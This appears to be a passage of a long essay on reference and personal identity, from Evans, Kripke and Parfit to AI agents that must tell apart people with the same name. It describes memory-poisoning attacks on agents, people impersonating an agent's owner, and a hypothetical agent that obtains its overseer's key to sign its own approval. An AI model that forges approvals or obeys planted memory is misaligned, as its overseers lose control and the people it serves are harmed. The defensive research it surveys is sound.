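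To explain such cases, Evans proposed that a speaker's use of a name is about the dominant source of the information the speaker associates with it. A source is whoever the information came from, even if it is false. All of Tom's false beliefs came from Ann, so Evans agrees with Kripke that they are about her. But suppose Ann wrote only the first two letters, and Beth, pretending to be Ann, wrote the next thirty. Most of Tom's information then comes from Beth, so he may well be thinking about Beth when he thinks about "Ann".

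The change can be gradual. Evans imagines that you know a man slightly, and that his identical twin takes his place without your noticing. At first most of your information comes from the first man, so when you see the twin, you mistake him for the first man. After a while neither man is the dominant source, and you have simply confused the two. In the end the twin is the dominant source, and your remaining error is about when you first met him. If you want to do "him" a favour, the wish concerns the first man at the start and the twin at the end, but in between it doesn't clearly concern either.

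Finding the dominant source takes more than counting letters. Evans thought that information spread over a whole life could outweigh a mass of detail about one part of it, and that the speaker's reason for interest also counts. If Tom wants to thank Ann for advice in her first letter, Ann may remain the dominant source despite the thirty letters from Beth. This is sensible, but it leaves the theory with no way to weigh one source against another. The theory is clearest when one person supplied nearly all the information, but people rarely disagree about those cases.

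### Two things under one name

Hartry Field thought that some terms never refer to just one thing. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1973 that "mass", as followers of Newton used it, partially refers to two things. In Newton's physics, an object's mass is the same for every observer and equals its momentum divided by its velocity. In relativity theory, no quantity has both properties. Rest mass is the same for every observer, but momentum divided by velocity gives relativistic mass, which is 1.25 times the rest mass for an object moving at 60% of the speed of light. Neither quantity is a better match for what Newton meant by "mass".

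Under Field's rule, a sentence containing a term with two readings is true if it is true on both, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. "Mass is the same for every observer" is true only of rest mass, so it is neither true nor false.

In *Confusion*, Camp (2002) defends a stricter view, using the example of Fred, who keeps an ant colony. Fred believes that it contains one big ant, which he calls Charley, but it contains two, Ant A and Ant B. Camp denies that "Charley" is ambiguous in the way that "flush" is. Someone who combined a poker manual's advice on flushes with a medical guide's would be reasoning badly, but if Fred sees Ant A eat and Ant B dig, and concludes that some ant both ate and dug, his argument has a good form. Camp concludes that Fred's arguments can be valid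 although nothing he says about Charley is true or false, not even "Charley is an ant".

In *The Logic of Confusion*, a review of the book, MacFarlane accepts both conclusions but gives a more psychological reason for them. Fred has one mental folder that collects information from two ants. The charge of equivocation would suit someone who had two folders and kept putting things in the wrong one. Camp holds that calling Fred confused tells others how to judge his reasoning and doesn't describe his mind. On that view, as MacFarlane puts it, calling someone confused is more like issuing a disabled driver's parking permit than describing a disability.

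Camp then needs a way to judge arguments without using truth. He imagines two experts, Sam and Sal, one who takes "Charley" to mean Ant A and one who takes it to mean Ant B. A simple sentence gets the value "yes" if at least one expert accepts it and neither rejects it, "no" if at least one rejects it and neither accepts it, "yes and no" if they disagree, and a question mark if neither has an opinion. Fixed rules determine the value of a longer sentence from the values of its parts. In a valid argument, the conclusion keeps any support the premises had and adds no new rejection.

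Suppose Fred wants Charley to be fed and warm. The table applies Field's rule and Camp's to the sentence "Charley is fed and warm".

| Ant A | Ant B | Field's rule | Camp's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| fed and warm | fed and warm | true | yes |
| fed and warm | hungry and cold | neither | yes and no |
| fed but cold | warm but hungry | false | yes and no |
| hungry and cold | hungry and cold | false | no |

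The third row is a problem for Camp. No ant is both fed and warm, so both experts would reject "Charley is fed and warm". But they disagree about "Charley is fed" and about "Charley is warm", and Camp's rules evaluate the whole sentence using only those disagreements. Fred would seem to have half succeeded when he has failed with both ants. MacFarlane points out this anomaly in general terms and objects that Fred can no longer use values of this kind to judge what would be good for him.

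Camp's rules also reject some ordinary reasoning. Suppose Ant A is ill, Ant B is well and both are young. "Charley is ill or old" and "Charley is not ill" each get "yes and no", but "Charley is old" gets a plain "no", so Fred may not infer it from the other two. MacFarlane tentatively suggests calling a sentence true or false only from a perspective, with one perspective for each ant. All the usual forms of argument then remain valid, and in the third row, Fred's wish fails from both perspectives.

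Under all three approaches, Fred should look after both ants. His wish then comes true on Field's rule, while on Camp's view it can't strictly come true, but both experts would approve. This advice doesn't help if Fred discovers the second ant and has room for only one. If he watched both about equally, neither is the dominant source of what he knows, and studying his past won't reveal which one was Charley.

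### One man under two names

Kripke's puzzle about belief reverses Fred's mistake. Peter hears of a famous pianist called Paderewski. Later, among different people, he hears of a Paderewski who led the Polish nationalists and became prime minister. Peter doubts that politicians are musical, so he wrongly concludes that they were two men. He then agrees with "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the pianist, and with "Paderewski had no musical talent" when thinking of the politician.

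It is hard to say whether Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent. Kripke considers the possible answers through the parallel case of Pierre, a Frenchman who has heard that "Londres" is pretty. Pierre moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and decides that "London" is not pretty, without realising that both names refer to the same city. He hasn't given up his old belief, since he still repeats it in French. He also has the new one, because he now talks about London exactly as his neighbours do. But if he has both, he contradicts himself, and he couldn't discover this by logic alone. Kripke admits that he has no solution.

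Descriptions don't help here either. Pierre could associate the same descriptions with both names, such as being the capital of England and containing Buckingham Palace. He would only have to believe that "Angleterre" and "England" name two countries, each with its own palace.

McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, argues that Kripke's puzzle isn't specific to belief or to names. Suppose Peter is giving a dinner and wants Paderewski the pianist to come and Paderewski the politician to stay away, not knowing that they are the same man. Whether Paderewski comes or stays at home, one wish is fulfilled and the other is not. On the causal picture, both wishes are about the same man, but that doesn't tell a doorman whether to let him in. It is also true that Peter wants to see the man he thinks of as a pianist, but knowing this wouldn't help the doorman either. Kripke likewise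 objects that redescribing Pierre's situation doesn't dissolve the puzzle. One of Peter's wishes has to change, but he has no reason to change either until he learns that the two men are one.

Peter's plans can also fail without any error in his reasoning. In Kripke's example, Pierre believes that if New York is pretty, so is London. He also believes that London is not pretty, but he can't conclude that New York isn't, because he holds the first belief under the name "Londres" and doesn't realize that this is London. In the same way, Peter may resolve to hire a piano if Paderewski the pianist comes, hear that Paderewski the prime minister has accepted, and not hire one because he doesn't realize they are the same man.

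### A person who divides

Fred and Peter are wrong about how many individuals there are, and a better-informed observer could correct them. Derek Parfit discusses cases in which knowing more would not help, even for the best-informed observer. In the main example in *Personal Identity* (Parfit 1971), which comes from David Wiggins, surgeons divide the brain of one person (here called Ann) and put each half into a new body. The two people who wake up (here called Lea and Ruth) both have Ann's character and seem to remember her life.

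Parfit assumes that Ann would survive if surgeons moved her whole brain to a new body. People have also survived with half of their brain destroyed. It seems to follow that if the half that went to Ruth had been lost, Ann would have survived as Lea. But Ruth's operation also succeeded, and Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" Ann can't be only one of the two, because the halves are exactly alike and nothing could make her Lea rather than Ruth. If she is both, then Lea and Ruth are one person, although they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other. Lea and Ruth could also be two people who together make up a third. But if they fought a duel and one died, it would be unclear whether this was murder or suicide, and how many people were left.

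Parfit concludes that the question has no true answer, just as there may be no true answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066. He also concludes that the question doesn't matter, because Ann's relations to Lea and to Ruth each contain everything that people care about in ordinary survival. If Ann dreaded the operation as a kind of death, she would be like someone who refused a drug that doubled their lifespan, except that her extra years would run at the same time as the others.

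Parfit mainly discusses what people want for themselves, but the argument also applies to what they want for others. Suppose a friend has promised Ann £1,000 a month. If the promise depended on identity, the friend would have to discover which woman is Ann, or stop paying because neither is. Parfit advises giving each branch the importance we would normally give to identity, so Lea and Ruth have equally good claims. This doesn't settle how much each should receive. The friend could honour both claims in full by paying each woman £1,000, at double the original cost, or keep to that cost by paying each £500, which is less than Ann was promised.

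The problem grows if people keep dividing. After five rounds, Ann would have 32 successors, who could together claim £32,000 a month. Parfit imagines beings who reproduce in this way, and suggests that a distant successor has little more in common with the original than a great-great-grandson does, because memories fade and plans change along every branch. This is a reason to let the claims shrink, but it doesn't determine how fast.

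Parfit thinks a rule can tell us when to speak of identity, for example that Lea is Ann as long as nobody else has inherited Ann's mind. But if the friend's promise followed this rule, Lea's income would depend on whether an operation on someone else had succeeded. Bernard Williams had proposed that the grounds for asserting an important judgement should differ importantly from the grounds for denying it. He used this principle to argue against basing identity on mental continuity at all. Parfit draws a different conclusion from it. Lea's connection to Ann is the same whether or not Ruth wakes up, so Lea's claim should be equally strong in both cases.

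Combining people raises the same questions. Parfit imagines two people whose bodies grow together while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up with both sets of memories. If one of them wanted to see Venice and the other Padua, the new person wants to see both. If one always voted Labour and the other Conservative, and they felt equally strongly, the new person is a floating voter. Parfit thinks that this is neither clearly survival nor clearly death, and that survival can therefore be a matter of degree. Suppose an uncle wants Ann to inherit his house and Ben to get nothing, and Ann and Ben combine. The uncle could leave the new person half of the house, but there is little reason to choose half except that it is the average of what he wanted each of them to get.

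### Two people from the start

David Lewis wanted to keep both Parfit's view that mental continuity is what matters and the common-sense view that identity is what matters. In "Survival and Identity" (1976), he treats a person as a series of brief stages, each mentally continuous or connected with every other. Ann's life before the operation forms one such series with Lea's life and another with Ruth's. On this account, two people existed from the start and shared all their stages until the surgeons separated them, as two roads can share a stretch before a fork. Two stages are mentally continuous exactly when at least one person has both, so there seems to be no need to choose between continuity and identity.

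Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, objects that this picks out the wrong person. Suppose Lea dies soon after the operation and Ruth lives for decades. Before the operation, Lea's stage is mentally continuous with Ruth's old age, so on the continuity view Lea has what matters in survival. But Ruth's old age is not part of Lea's life, so on the identity view Lea doesn't have it. Parfit also finds it odd to count someone as two people only because of what will happen later, like claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

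Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that Lea and Ruth share one mind before the operation, so neither can have a wish that the other lacks. If they know what is coming, the nearest they can get to an ordinary wish to survive is a plural wish, which can be weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). If Lea dies early, the strong wish fails for both women. But Ruth clearly has what anyone wants from survival, so Lewis concludes that the weak wish is the one that counts, and that it comes true for Lea as well.

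If the women don't expect to divide, they think "let me survive". Lewis holds that this wish can't come true, because it presupposes that there is only one of them. Since Ruth still seems to get what she wanted, she must have had the weak wish too, without thinking about it. Lewis believes the same is true of everyone.

This defence works better for survival than for most other wishes. If the friend wants Ann to finish the novel she is writing, it is enough for one of the two women to finish it. If he wants Ann to be free of pain, he won't be content if Lea is comfortable but Ruth is in agony. If he wants Ann never to learn a secret, his wish fails as soon as either of them hears it. The last two wishes come true only when they are true of both women, which is exactly when Field's rule would count them as true. So even if Lewis is right that there were always two people, the friend still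 has to work out from the point of each wish whether one of them is enough.

### Whether there is an answer to find

Parfit later called the question of who Ann would be after the operation empty. Someone could know everything that happened to the brain, to Lea and to Ruth without being able to answer it, and would not be missing any fact. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) allows that people may still refine the concept of a person and adopt the simplest and least arbitrary description, which is that Ann is neither woman. He won't call this description true, and he thinks it is the best one only if identity isn't what matters. A court that overlooked that condition could wrongly disinherit both women. If a will left a house to Ann "provided she is still living", the court might adopt the description and treat her division as her death.

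Parfit's main argument that some identity questions have no answer uses a range of imagined cases. The person who wakes up has all of Ann's body and mind in the first case and none of either in the last, and each case differs only slightly from the one before. If there were always an answer, one tiny change somewhere in the range would have to turn Ann into someone else. Anthony Brueckner objected that Parfit needs two sharp lines of his own, one where the unclear cases begin and another where they end. Parfit admits that he can't solve this problem, but he doesn't think it shows that every case is clear. He also accepts that there would always be an answer if a person were something further besides a body and a mental life, such as a soul, so the disagreement about Ann depends partly on a much older one about what people are.

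Kripke's picture is compatible with Parfit's conclusion. The chain of uses leads from the friend's word "Ann" back to the woman who first had the name, but it doesn't determine which later person, if any, she became. The two views conflict if someone assumes that more investigation would always settle such questions. A blood test could settle the case of Jack and the switched babies by showing which man the mother had named, but no test could settle the case of Lea and Ruth. People readily accept this about companies. When a company divides, the plan of division lists which new company takes over each contract, and nobody needs to ask which of them is really the old company.

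Researchers who study ontology identification make a related point about values. A diamond maximiser has to decide whether carbon-14 diamond counts as diamond. Similarly, anyone who redefines a person in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has to decide whether a chimpanzee, which has a smaller frontal cortex and lacks recursive language, counts as a person. Knowing every fact about chimpanzee brains would not settle this, because the question is how much to care about chimpanzees. An AI that rebinds a goal about people to its new categories settles the question anyway, even if nobody meant it to.

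The same researchers advise against having an AI divide its efforts among the possible readings as if one were true and it didn't know which. Giving a probability of 0.5 that Lea is Ann would be this kind of mistake. When a matcher gives a probability of 0.5 that two records belong to the same person, a birth certificate could raise it to 0.95 or lower it to 0.05. But Lea and Ruth have an equal claim to the same birth certificate, so it can't settle whether Lea is Ann.

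A choice can be unavoidable even when nobody has divided. If the director knew only one of the two Chens when writing the rule, an investigation could establish which one. But if the director had exchanged emails with both men for years and thought they were one person, the director is in Fred's position. Anyone who knows there are two Chens can tell them apart, but the old rule was never about either one in particular, so the director will have to write a new rule.

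## Can identifiers, or asking a human, settle who is meant?

The new rule could give Alex Chen's staff number, since two men have that name. A security engineer would go further and not let the assistant decide who approved a payment. Each employee would have an account with a permanent number, and the payment software would accept approvals only from someone logged in to Chen's account, number 4417. If the assistant filed a message from Kumar under Chen, Kumar still couldn't approve a payment, because he can't log in to that account.

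In the earlier model's terms, the log-in system now supplies the partition for payments. Two approvals are grouped together if and only if they come from the same account, however the assistant interprets the names on them.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, make this case for AI agents in general. They work for a company that sells such software. They assume that an attacker controls everything the language model writes, so a safe design cannot let the model decide its own permissions. A separate program, the broker, gives each agent a signed token that limits what it can do. If the agent passes part of its task to a second agent, the broker issues a narrower token that only the second agent can use. Before every action, the broker checks the token's signature and limits, and the identity of the agent presenting it. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked second agent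 could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad credential.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found that when agents checked a stable account number, they resisted people posing as their owners, but in another channel a superficial sign of identity was enough to deceive them.

One attack on the broker did succeed, in which the attacker presented the victim's identity along with a stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi had assumed that the identity check works, so they don't count this as a flaw. But it means the design is only as reliable as the link between an account and its owner.

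### What a credential proves

According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for online identity, a log-in shows that someone possesses and controls a password, device or other credential that belongs to an account. It doesn't show which human is using the credential. If a colleague has Chen's phone and knows his password, the payment software can't distinguish the colleague's approval from Chen's.

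Fingerprints and faces are harder to lend, but they aren't secret, so NIST allows them only with a physical device. A fingerprint also can't show whether Chen is approving the payment freely. No password would have helped with Parfit's divided Ann, because Lea and Ruth would both remember it.

### From enrolment to death

An account number is permanent, but the link between the number and a person has a history, and it can break at several points.

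The first is enrolment. NIST's volume on this subject in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for checking a new user. The service first works out whether the applicant is a single, distinct person among those it serves. It then checks that the applicant's documents are genuine, and finally that they belong to the applicant. The first step, which the guidelines call "identity resolution", is entity resolution. The service compares names, birth dates, addresses and government numbers, as a matcher does. If a clerk gives the second Alex Chen a log-in to the first one's account, the wrong person will have the permission even though every later log-in is technically correct.

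Such mistakes happen at clinics. In interviews for *Experiences of Latinos with limited English proficiency with patient registration systems*, patients with two surnames said staff couldn't find them because a record listed only one of the names. Another patient was given a stranger's file and noticed only because the date of birth was wrong. The first error is a missed merge, the second confuses two people, and both occurred before any credential could help.

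People also share credentials. Temoshok and colleagues let services confirm an applicant's identity by posting a code to their address, but warn that relatives and close associates can intercept it. One person may also have several accounts, such as a personal one and a business one. The service must then keep a list of which accounts belong together. This links the accounts, in Goodman's sense, without merging them, so Chen can keep a permission he has as an employee out of his private account.

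Many log-in systems give each user an internal number that is never reused, but allow a username or email address to pass from one person to another. If Chen leaves and his successor takes over the address "finance@", a permission tied to that address goes to the successor. As with the mayor, that is right only if the director meant whoever holds the job.

If Chen loses his phone, someone has to decide whether the person asking for a new one is Chen. This repeats the identity check made at enrolment, except that an impostor now has an incentive to hurry it. Temoshok and colleagues advise services to encourage users to register at least two separate ways to log in, so that this check is needed less often.

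When an authoritative source reports a user's death, the service must close the account. This suits permissions, which should normally end at death, but protections should often continue. Suppose Chen's employer has promised never to disclose his medical history and has attached the promise to his account. After closing the account, the service may delete the personal details in it. The promise would then refer to an account number that no longer identifies anyone, while copies of his medical records remain elsewhere.

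### Whose word counts

A stable account can also help an agent decide which of the things it has read it may act on. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, propose a memory system based on the principle that authority over someone the agent serves comes only from that person's own assertions, instructions and authorizations. The software records how each sentence reached the agent and labels every claim it stores in three ways:

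- its kind, which is one of description, attribute (a fact about someone), preference, rule or permission, in rising order of how much it binds the agent;
- its authority, which is the highest kind that its source may establish;
- its scope, which is the set of people over whom that authority holds.

A claim counts as the kind of claim it appears to be only if its source has the authority to establish that kind. Otherwise, it counts as the strongest kind its source can establish. The agent's own user can establish anything up to a permission. Another person in a conversation can establish facts about themselves, while a web page, email or document can establish only that it contains certain words. Suppose Kumar emails the agent that "the director has cleared Alex Kumar to approve payments". The claim has the form of a permission but counts only as a description because it came in an email.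 The agent can tell the director about the email, but it can't treat it as grounds to pay anyone.

Li and colleagues tested *SAFE-Mem* on attacks that plant false preferences, policies and permissions in an agent's memory. With GPT-5.6-terra as the model, 26.7% of the attacks succeeded against an undefended memory and 2.6% against *SAFE-Mem*. With a rival defence, 2.7% succeeded, but the agent could answer from only 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember, compared with 86.3% with *SAFE-Mem*.

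The labels record who spoke but not whom the speaker meant. If the director says "Alex may approve payments", the software can correctly identify the director as the speaker and still give the permission to the wrong Alex.

The principle can also leave people the agent doesn't serve without protection. Suppose Cara, a customer, emails "please don't give Ben my new address". Her email comes from outside, so it can't create a rule unless someone with authority adopts it. Ignoring outsiders is safe when they try to grant permissions, but here it leaves Cara's address unprotected. The designers could let any email create a temporary protection until the director reviews it. But then Kumar could hold up Chen's work with an email, much as strangers could stop ChatGPT by writing a blocked name.

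### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have tested better identifiers on patients, who can't log in. A clinician's log-in shows who is giving an order, but not whether the order is in the right patient's record. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff allowed a patient whose heart had stopped to die because of a "do not resuscitate" order in another patient's record, which someone had opened by mistake.

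The physician Jason Adelman and his colleagues studied such errors by searching for orders that a clinician placed for one patient, cancelled within ten minutes, and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. The table gives the results of three of their studies. An odds ratio below 1 means errors were less likely in the first group named.

| Comparison | Wrong-patient events | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
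|---|---|---|
| Newborns with distinct temporary names and newborns with generic ones | 36.3% fewer | 0.64 (0.42–0.97) |
| Clinicians limited to one open record and clinicians allowed four | 90.7 and 88.0 per 100,000 order sessions | 1.03 (0.90–1.20) |
| Twins, triplets and so on, and babies born singly | 66.0 and 41.7 per 100,000 orders | 1.75 (1.39–2.20) |

The first row comes from *Use of temporary names for newborns and associated risks* (2015). Some hospitals called every newborn "Babyboy" or "Babygirl" until the parents chose a name, so an intensive care unit could be full of patients with nearly the same identifier. At a hospital in New York, the researchers added the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl", and compared the year before the change with the year after. About 1,100 babies were in the unit each year.

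The result is encouraging but uncertain, because no comparison unit kept the old names and the interval runs from a large benefit to almost none. Childs and Carr (2015), in *Distinct NICU newborn naming linked to reduced error*, add that staff may have been more careful because they knew about the study, and that nobody had validated the measure in newborn intensive care. In earlier research, 76.2% of the events the measure flagged were real errors. It also misses every error that the clinician didn't notice. If clearer names helped clinicians notice their mistakes, the true improvement was larger than the measured one.

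The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, later required distinct names for newborns, as AHRQ PSNet's *Risk of wrong-patient orders among multiple vs singleton births* (2019) reports. But twins have the same mother, so names based on hers do little to tell them apart. *Risk of Wrong-Patient Orders among Multiple vs Singleton Births* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) examined 10,819 babies in six units that already used distinct names. Clinicians confused twins and other multiples with unrelated babies about as often as they confused single babies with each other. The extra errors among multiples, 29.9 per 100,000 orders, were mix-ups between siblings. Clinicians placed an order for the wrong baby in one in seven sets of twins.

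Temporary names cause splits too, because parents later replace them. *Evaluating patient data quality in South Africa’s National Health Laboratory Service* covers 217,660 tests that laboratories first registered under a name based on "baby" and that the service later linked to another test. Only 3.9% of them were linked to a test under a given name. The rest may not all be missed merges, since some of these babies may never have been tested under a given name, but the figure suggests that the service often fails to link a child's tests when the name changes. A number that stays with the child would avoid this.

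The second row of the table shows that a plausible safeguard may not work. US guidance used to recommend that clinicians open only one patient's record at a time, so that they couldn't return to the wrong one after an interruption. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one record or a limit of four, and found no significant difference over 4.5 million order sessions. Clinicians allowed four records had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions, so the trial can't rule out a benefit in the sessions where they would have used more. Weatherford and colleagues also report that clinicians got round such limits by using a colleague's log-in, which made the clinician's identity, the one identification that had been reliable, less reliable. The 2024 revision of the guidance dropped the recommendation.

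The same revision strengthened the advice to show a photograph in each patient's record. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of a wrong-patient event at one children's hospital system were 40% lower when the record had a photograph. This wasn't a randomised trial, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways. But a photograph is useful because, unlike a password, it doesn't require the patient to do anything when the clinician uses it.

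### People who never log in

That property matters because the people an agent should protect usually can't prove to it who they are. Chen will log in because he wants to approve payments. Kumar has no account with the company and may not know that the rule about launch news exists. If he wants the news, he has a reason to hide who he is. The pedestrian in Tempe had no way to identify herself to the car, and her safety shouldn't have depended on her doing so.

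Strict identifiers also lead to the wrong kind of error for protections. Software that relies on account numbers treats two records as different people unless their numbers match, so it misses some merges but makes few false ones. That suits permissions, but it leaves Kumar's private email address unprotected, because the address has no account number linking it to him. To protect it, the assistant needs the statistician's matcher, with a threshold low enough to act on suspicion alone.

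Some organisations could ask protected people to enrol. But a woman hiding from a violent former partner would then have to give her details to another database to keep them private, and Temoshok and colleagues warn that stored personal information may leak. Other people, such as babies, depend on someone else to carry their identifier. Health workers in Mozambique, interviewed for *Acceptability and perceived facilitators and barriers to the usability of biometric registration*, said they were unsure where to treat a child and what dose to give when the mother had lost the child's health card and couldn't remember the child's age.

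Sometimes a company can avoid the problem by turning a protection into a permission. Instead of sending launch news to everyone except Kumar, the assistant could post it where only people with a staff account can read it. Kumar then gets nothing at any of his addresses, even those the assistant doesn't know are his. This works well when the company can list everyone who should receive something. It doesn't work for a public announcement, or for a car, which will meet pedestrians nobody has listed.

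### Asking, and whom to ask

When an applicant lacks the right documents or has recently changed their name, the NIST guidelines let a trained official decide the case, and someone who knows the applicant can vouch for them. An agent could likewise ask a human whenever it was unsure who was meant. Researchers who study ontology identification have suggested that an AI ask its programmers when it doesn't know how to carry its goals over to a new model of the world.

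But the programmers are also individuals the AI has to find in its new model. Suppose the director ends the instructions with "if you're not sure who I mean, ask me". If the assistant's new model contains only bank accounts and messages, the assistant has to translate "me" just as it had to translate "Ash Ltd". The designers could tell the assistant to ask the company secretary if it is unsure who the director is, but then it has to find the secretary. However long the list gets, it either ends with someone the assistant can find without asking or leads back to someone already on it.

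Asking a human can go wrong even without a major change in the agent's model. If the director has left, the assistant has to know whether it needs the former director, who knows what the old rule meant, or the new one, who has the authority to replace it. If it has merged Kumar's records with the director's, it may ask Kumar himself whether he can approve payments. And if it asks Kumar whether he is the investor who mustn't hear about the launch, it breaks that rule by revealing that there is a launch.

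A fixed channel would stop the regress. The assistant could send every question to one particular terminal and obey any reply signed with one particular key, so it would never have to work out who the director is. If its actions and sensor readings stay the same when its model changes, as de Blanc assumes, this instruction needs no translation.

This is a good reply, but it assumes that nobody else can use the channel. Li and colleagues make the same assumption when they specify that attackers can't forge the records of how each message arrived. The agent itself may be the hardest party to exclude. If its goal is to receive a signed "yes", it has a reason to obtain the key and sign one itself, much as the agent in the earlier example might hold a photograph of Ann up to its camera. Keeping the key out of reach helps only while the agent is too weak to get it. A more lasting solution is for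 the agent to value the answer as evidence of what the director wants, but then its goal refers to the director again, and it has to know who the director is.

The researchers also suggest defining the programmers by their role, as the people who caused the AI's code to exist, and having the AI search for them again after each change of model. For an assistant built on a language model, a great many people fit that description, and few of them have heard of Alex Chen.

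The reply also assumes that the right person still holds the key. When the director leaves or loses the key, the company has to decide who should get a new one. This is also entity resolution, but it is done by people who can check a passport, telephone a former colleague and answer for the result. That is probably as much as anyone can reasonably expect for an office assistant.

Finally, the person who replies has to know the answer, and people can be misled by the label they are given. In 1898, The Hospital's *The Identification of Children at Fever Hospitals* described a London hospital where staff had swapped the names of two children admitted on the same day. One of them died. The other child's father, grandfather and brother-in-law sat beside the dying boy, believing he was theirs, and buried him without noticing the mistake. The dead boy's parents discovered it when they came to take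 their son home and found someone else's child waiting for them. An agent that asks "Is this the Alex Chen you meant?" supplies a label in the same way. It would do better to show the director both men's details and ask which one the rule was for.

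## Do better language models stop confusing people and objects?

An agent that can work out which Alex Chen someone meant has less need to ask. Some people expect identity errors to fade as language models improve, because better models pick up more clues. Others expect the errors to persist wherever there are too few clues. If two people called Alex work on the launch, "email Alex about the launch" doesn't show which one is meant, however capable the model is.

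Each side may be right about different errors. If an agent has to pick a candidate, and the most likely one has probability *p* given everything the agent can read, even a perfect reasoner will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*. In the earlier example, the most likely author of the message signed "Alex" was Chen, with probability 0.49, so an agent that had to name the author would be wrong at least 51% of the time. A better model can reduce the error rate to this minimum, but only more evidence can lower the minimum. An agent that may decline to act can have a lower error rate.

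### Tests in which the text contains the answer

Researchers first measured this skill with pronouns. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of sentence pairs called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Two tests from 2018 measure gender bias. WinoBias uses sentences about people in various jobs, and the systems of the time scored about 21 points lower when the pronoun's gender went against the stereotype for the job. GAP uses Wikipedia passages that contain two names and a pronoun, with equal numbers about men and women.

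Language models scored above 90% on the Winograd schemas in 2019, so the schemas are no longer useful for comparing today's models. A high average score on WinoBias is less reassuring, because most of a model's few mistakes could still be on sentences where the correct answer goes against a stereotype.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) describes a newer test, which uses short stories in which characters move up to four objects between up to four places, then asks where one object ended up. People had 40 seconds to read each story. When they had to write the answer, their accuracy fell from 87% with one object that stayed put to 65% with three objects that moved about. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters, stayed near 100% at every level of difficulty. In the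 older Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% in the smallest model to 89.6% in the largest on a test where guessing would score about 50%. Models could still track the objects when invented words replaced their names, so they weren't just guessing from where such objects are usually put.

This is good evidence for the optimists. But every story contained its answer, and no story had two keys that a reader could mistake for each other.

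### How a model keeps two people apart

When a text describes two people, a model has to keep track of which facts belong to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. They found that it adds a kind of name tag, which they call a binding ID, to these vectors. For the *k*-th person *e* and the *k*-th country *a*, the vectors are roughly

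*f*E(*e*) + *b*E(*k*) and *f*A(*a*) + *b*A(*k*),

where *f* represents the person or country and *b* is the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag has the same number as his.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by exchanging tags inside a model called LLaMA 30B while leaving the text alone.

| Tags exchanged | Accuracy about the first person | Accuracy about the second person |
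|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The two countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The two people's | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When one pair of tags was exchanged, the model answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging both pairs made the tags match again and restored the right answers. Random changes of the same kind did almost no harm. A swap can therefore happen entirely inside a model, where nobody reading its instructions or records would see it.

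The tags worked better in larger models, which again favours the optimists. But the tags number people by order of mention and don't record who anyone is. If a text calls two people just "Alex", a question about "Alex" presumably matches both tags equally well, so more accurate tags won't help the model choose.

Later work found that tags numbered by position are only part of the mechanism. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models longer lists, such as one in which Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie and so on. To answer "Who loves pie?", a model can find the position of the pie clause and fetch the name from there. In lists of 20, this worked well near the beginning and end but was imprecise in the middle, where it tended to point to neighbouring clauses. The models compensated by using the word "pie" to find its partner and by following a direct pointer to "Ann".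 A formula combining the three mechanisms predicted the models' next words with 95% agreement.

Models may also need to store several facts about each person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a layout like a spreadsheet, with one cell for each combination of a person and a kind of fact. It reports that when researchers gradually moved a fact's internal representation across this layout, the model's answer changed at the borders between cells.

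Some sentences that people find easy strain these mechanisms. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, told models that Alice prepares and Bob consumes food, and that Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks, then asked what one of them prepares or consumes. To answer, a model has to attach facts about two people to the word "food". Qwen3-32B did little better than chance, and much larger models often failed too. Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences gave the same facts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded even with the compressed version, so this confusion seems to disappear as models become more capable.

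A model can also give the wrong answer when its internal state contains the right one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) listed eight entities with an obligation for each, added 64 random tokens (words or pieces of words) as a distraction, and asked what one entity had to do. The list resembles an agent's rules about particular people. They also trained a simple classifier (a probe) to read the answer from the model's internal state. When a model answered wrongly, the probe found the right obligation about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random pick from the eight.

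Ravulapalli and colleagues corrected some errors by pushing the model's internal state towards the probe's answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models, by 17 points on average, but also made some correct answers wrong. They tested only small models, and the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, already answered 98% of the questions correctly. If a model has the information but fails to use it, training or a larger model can plausibly fix the problem.

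### People the model already knows about

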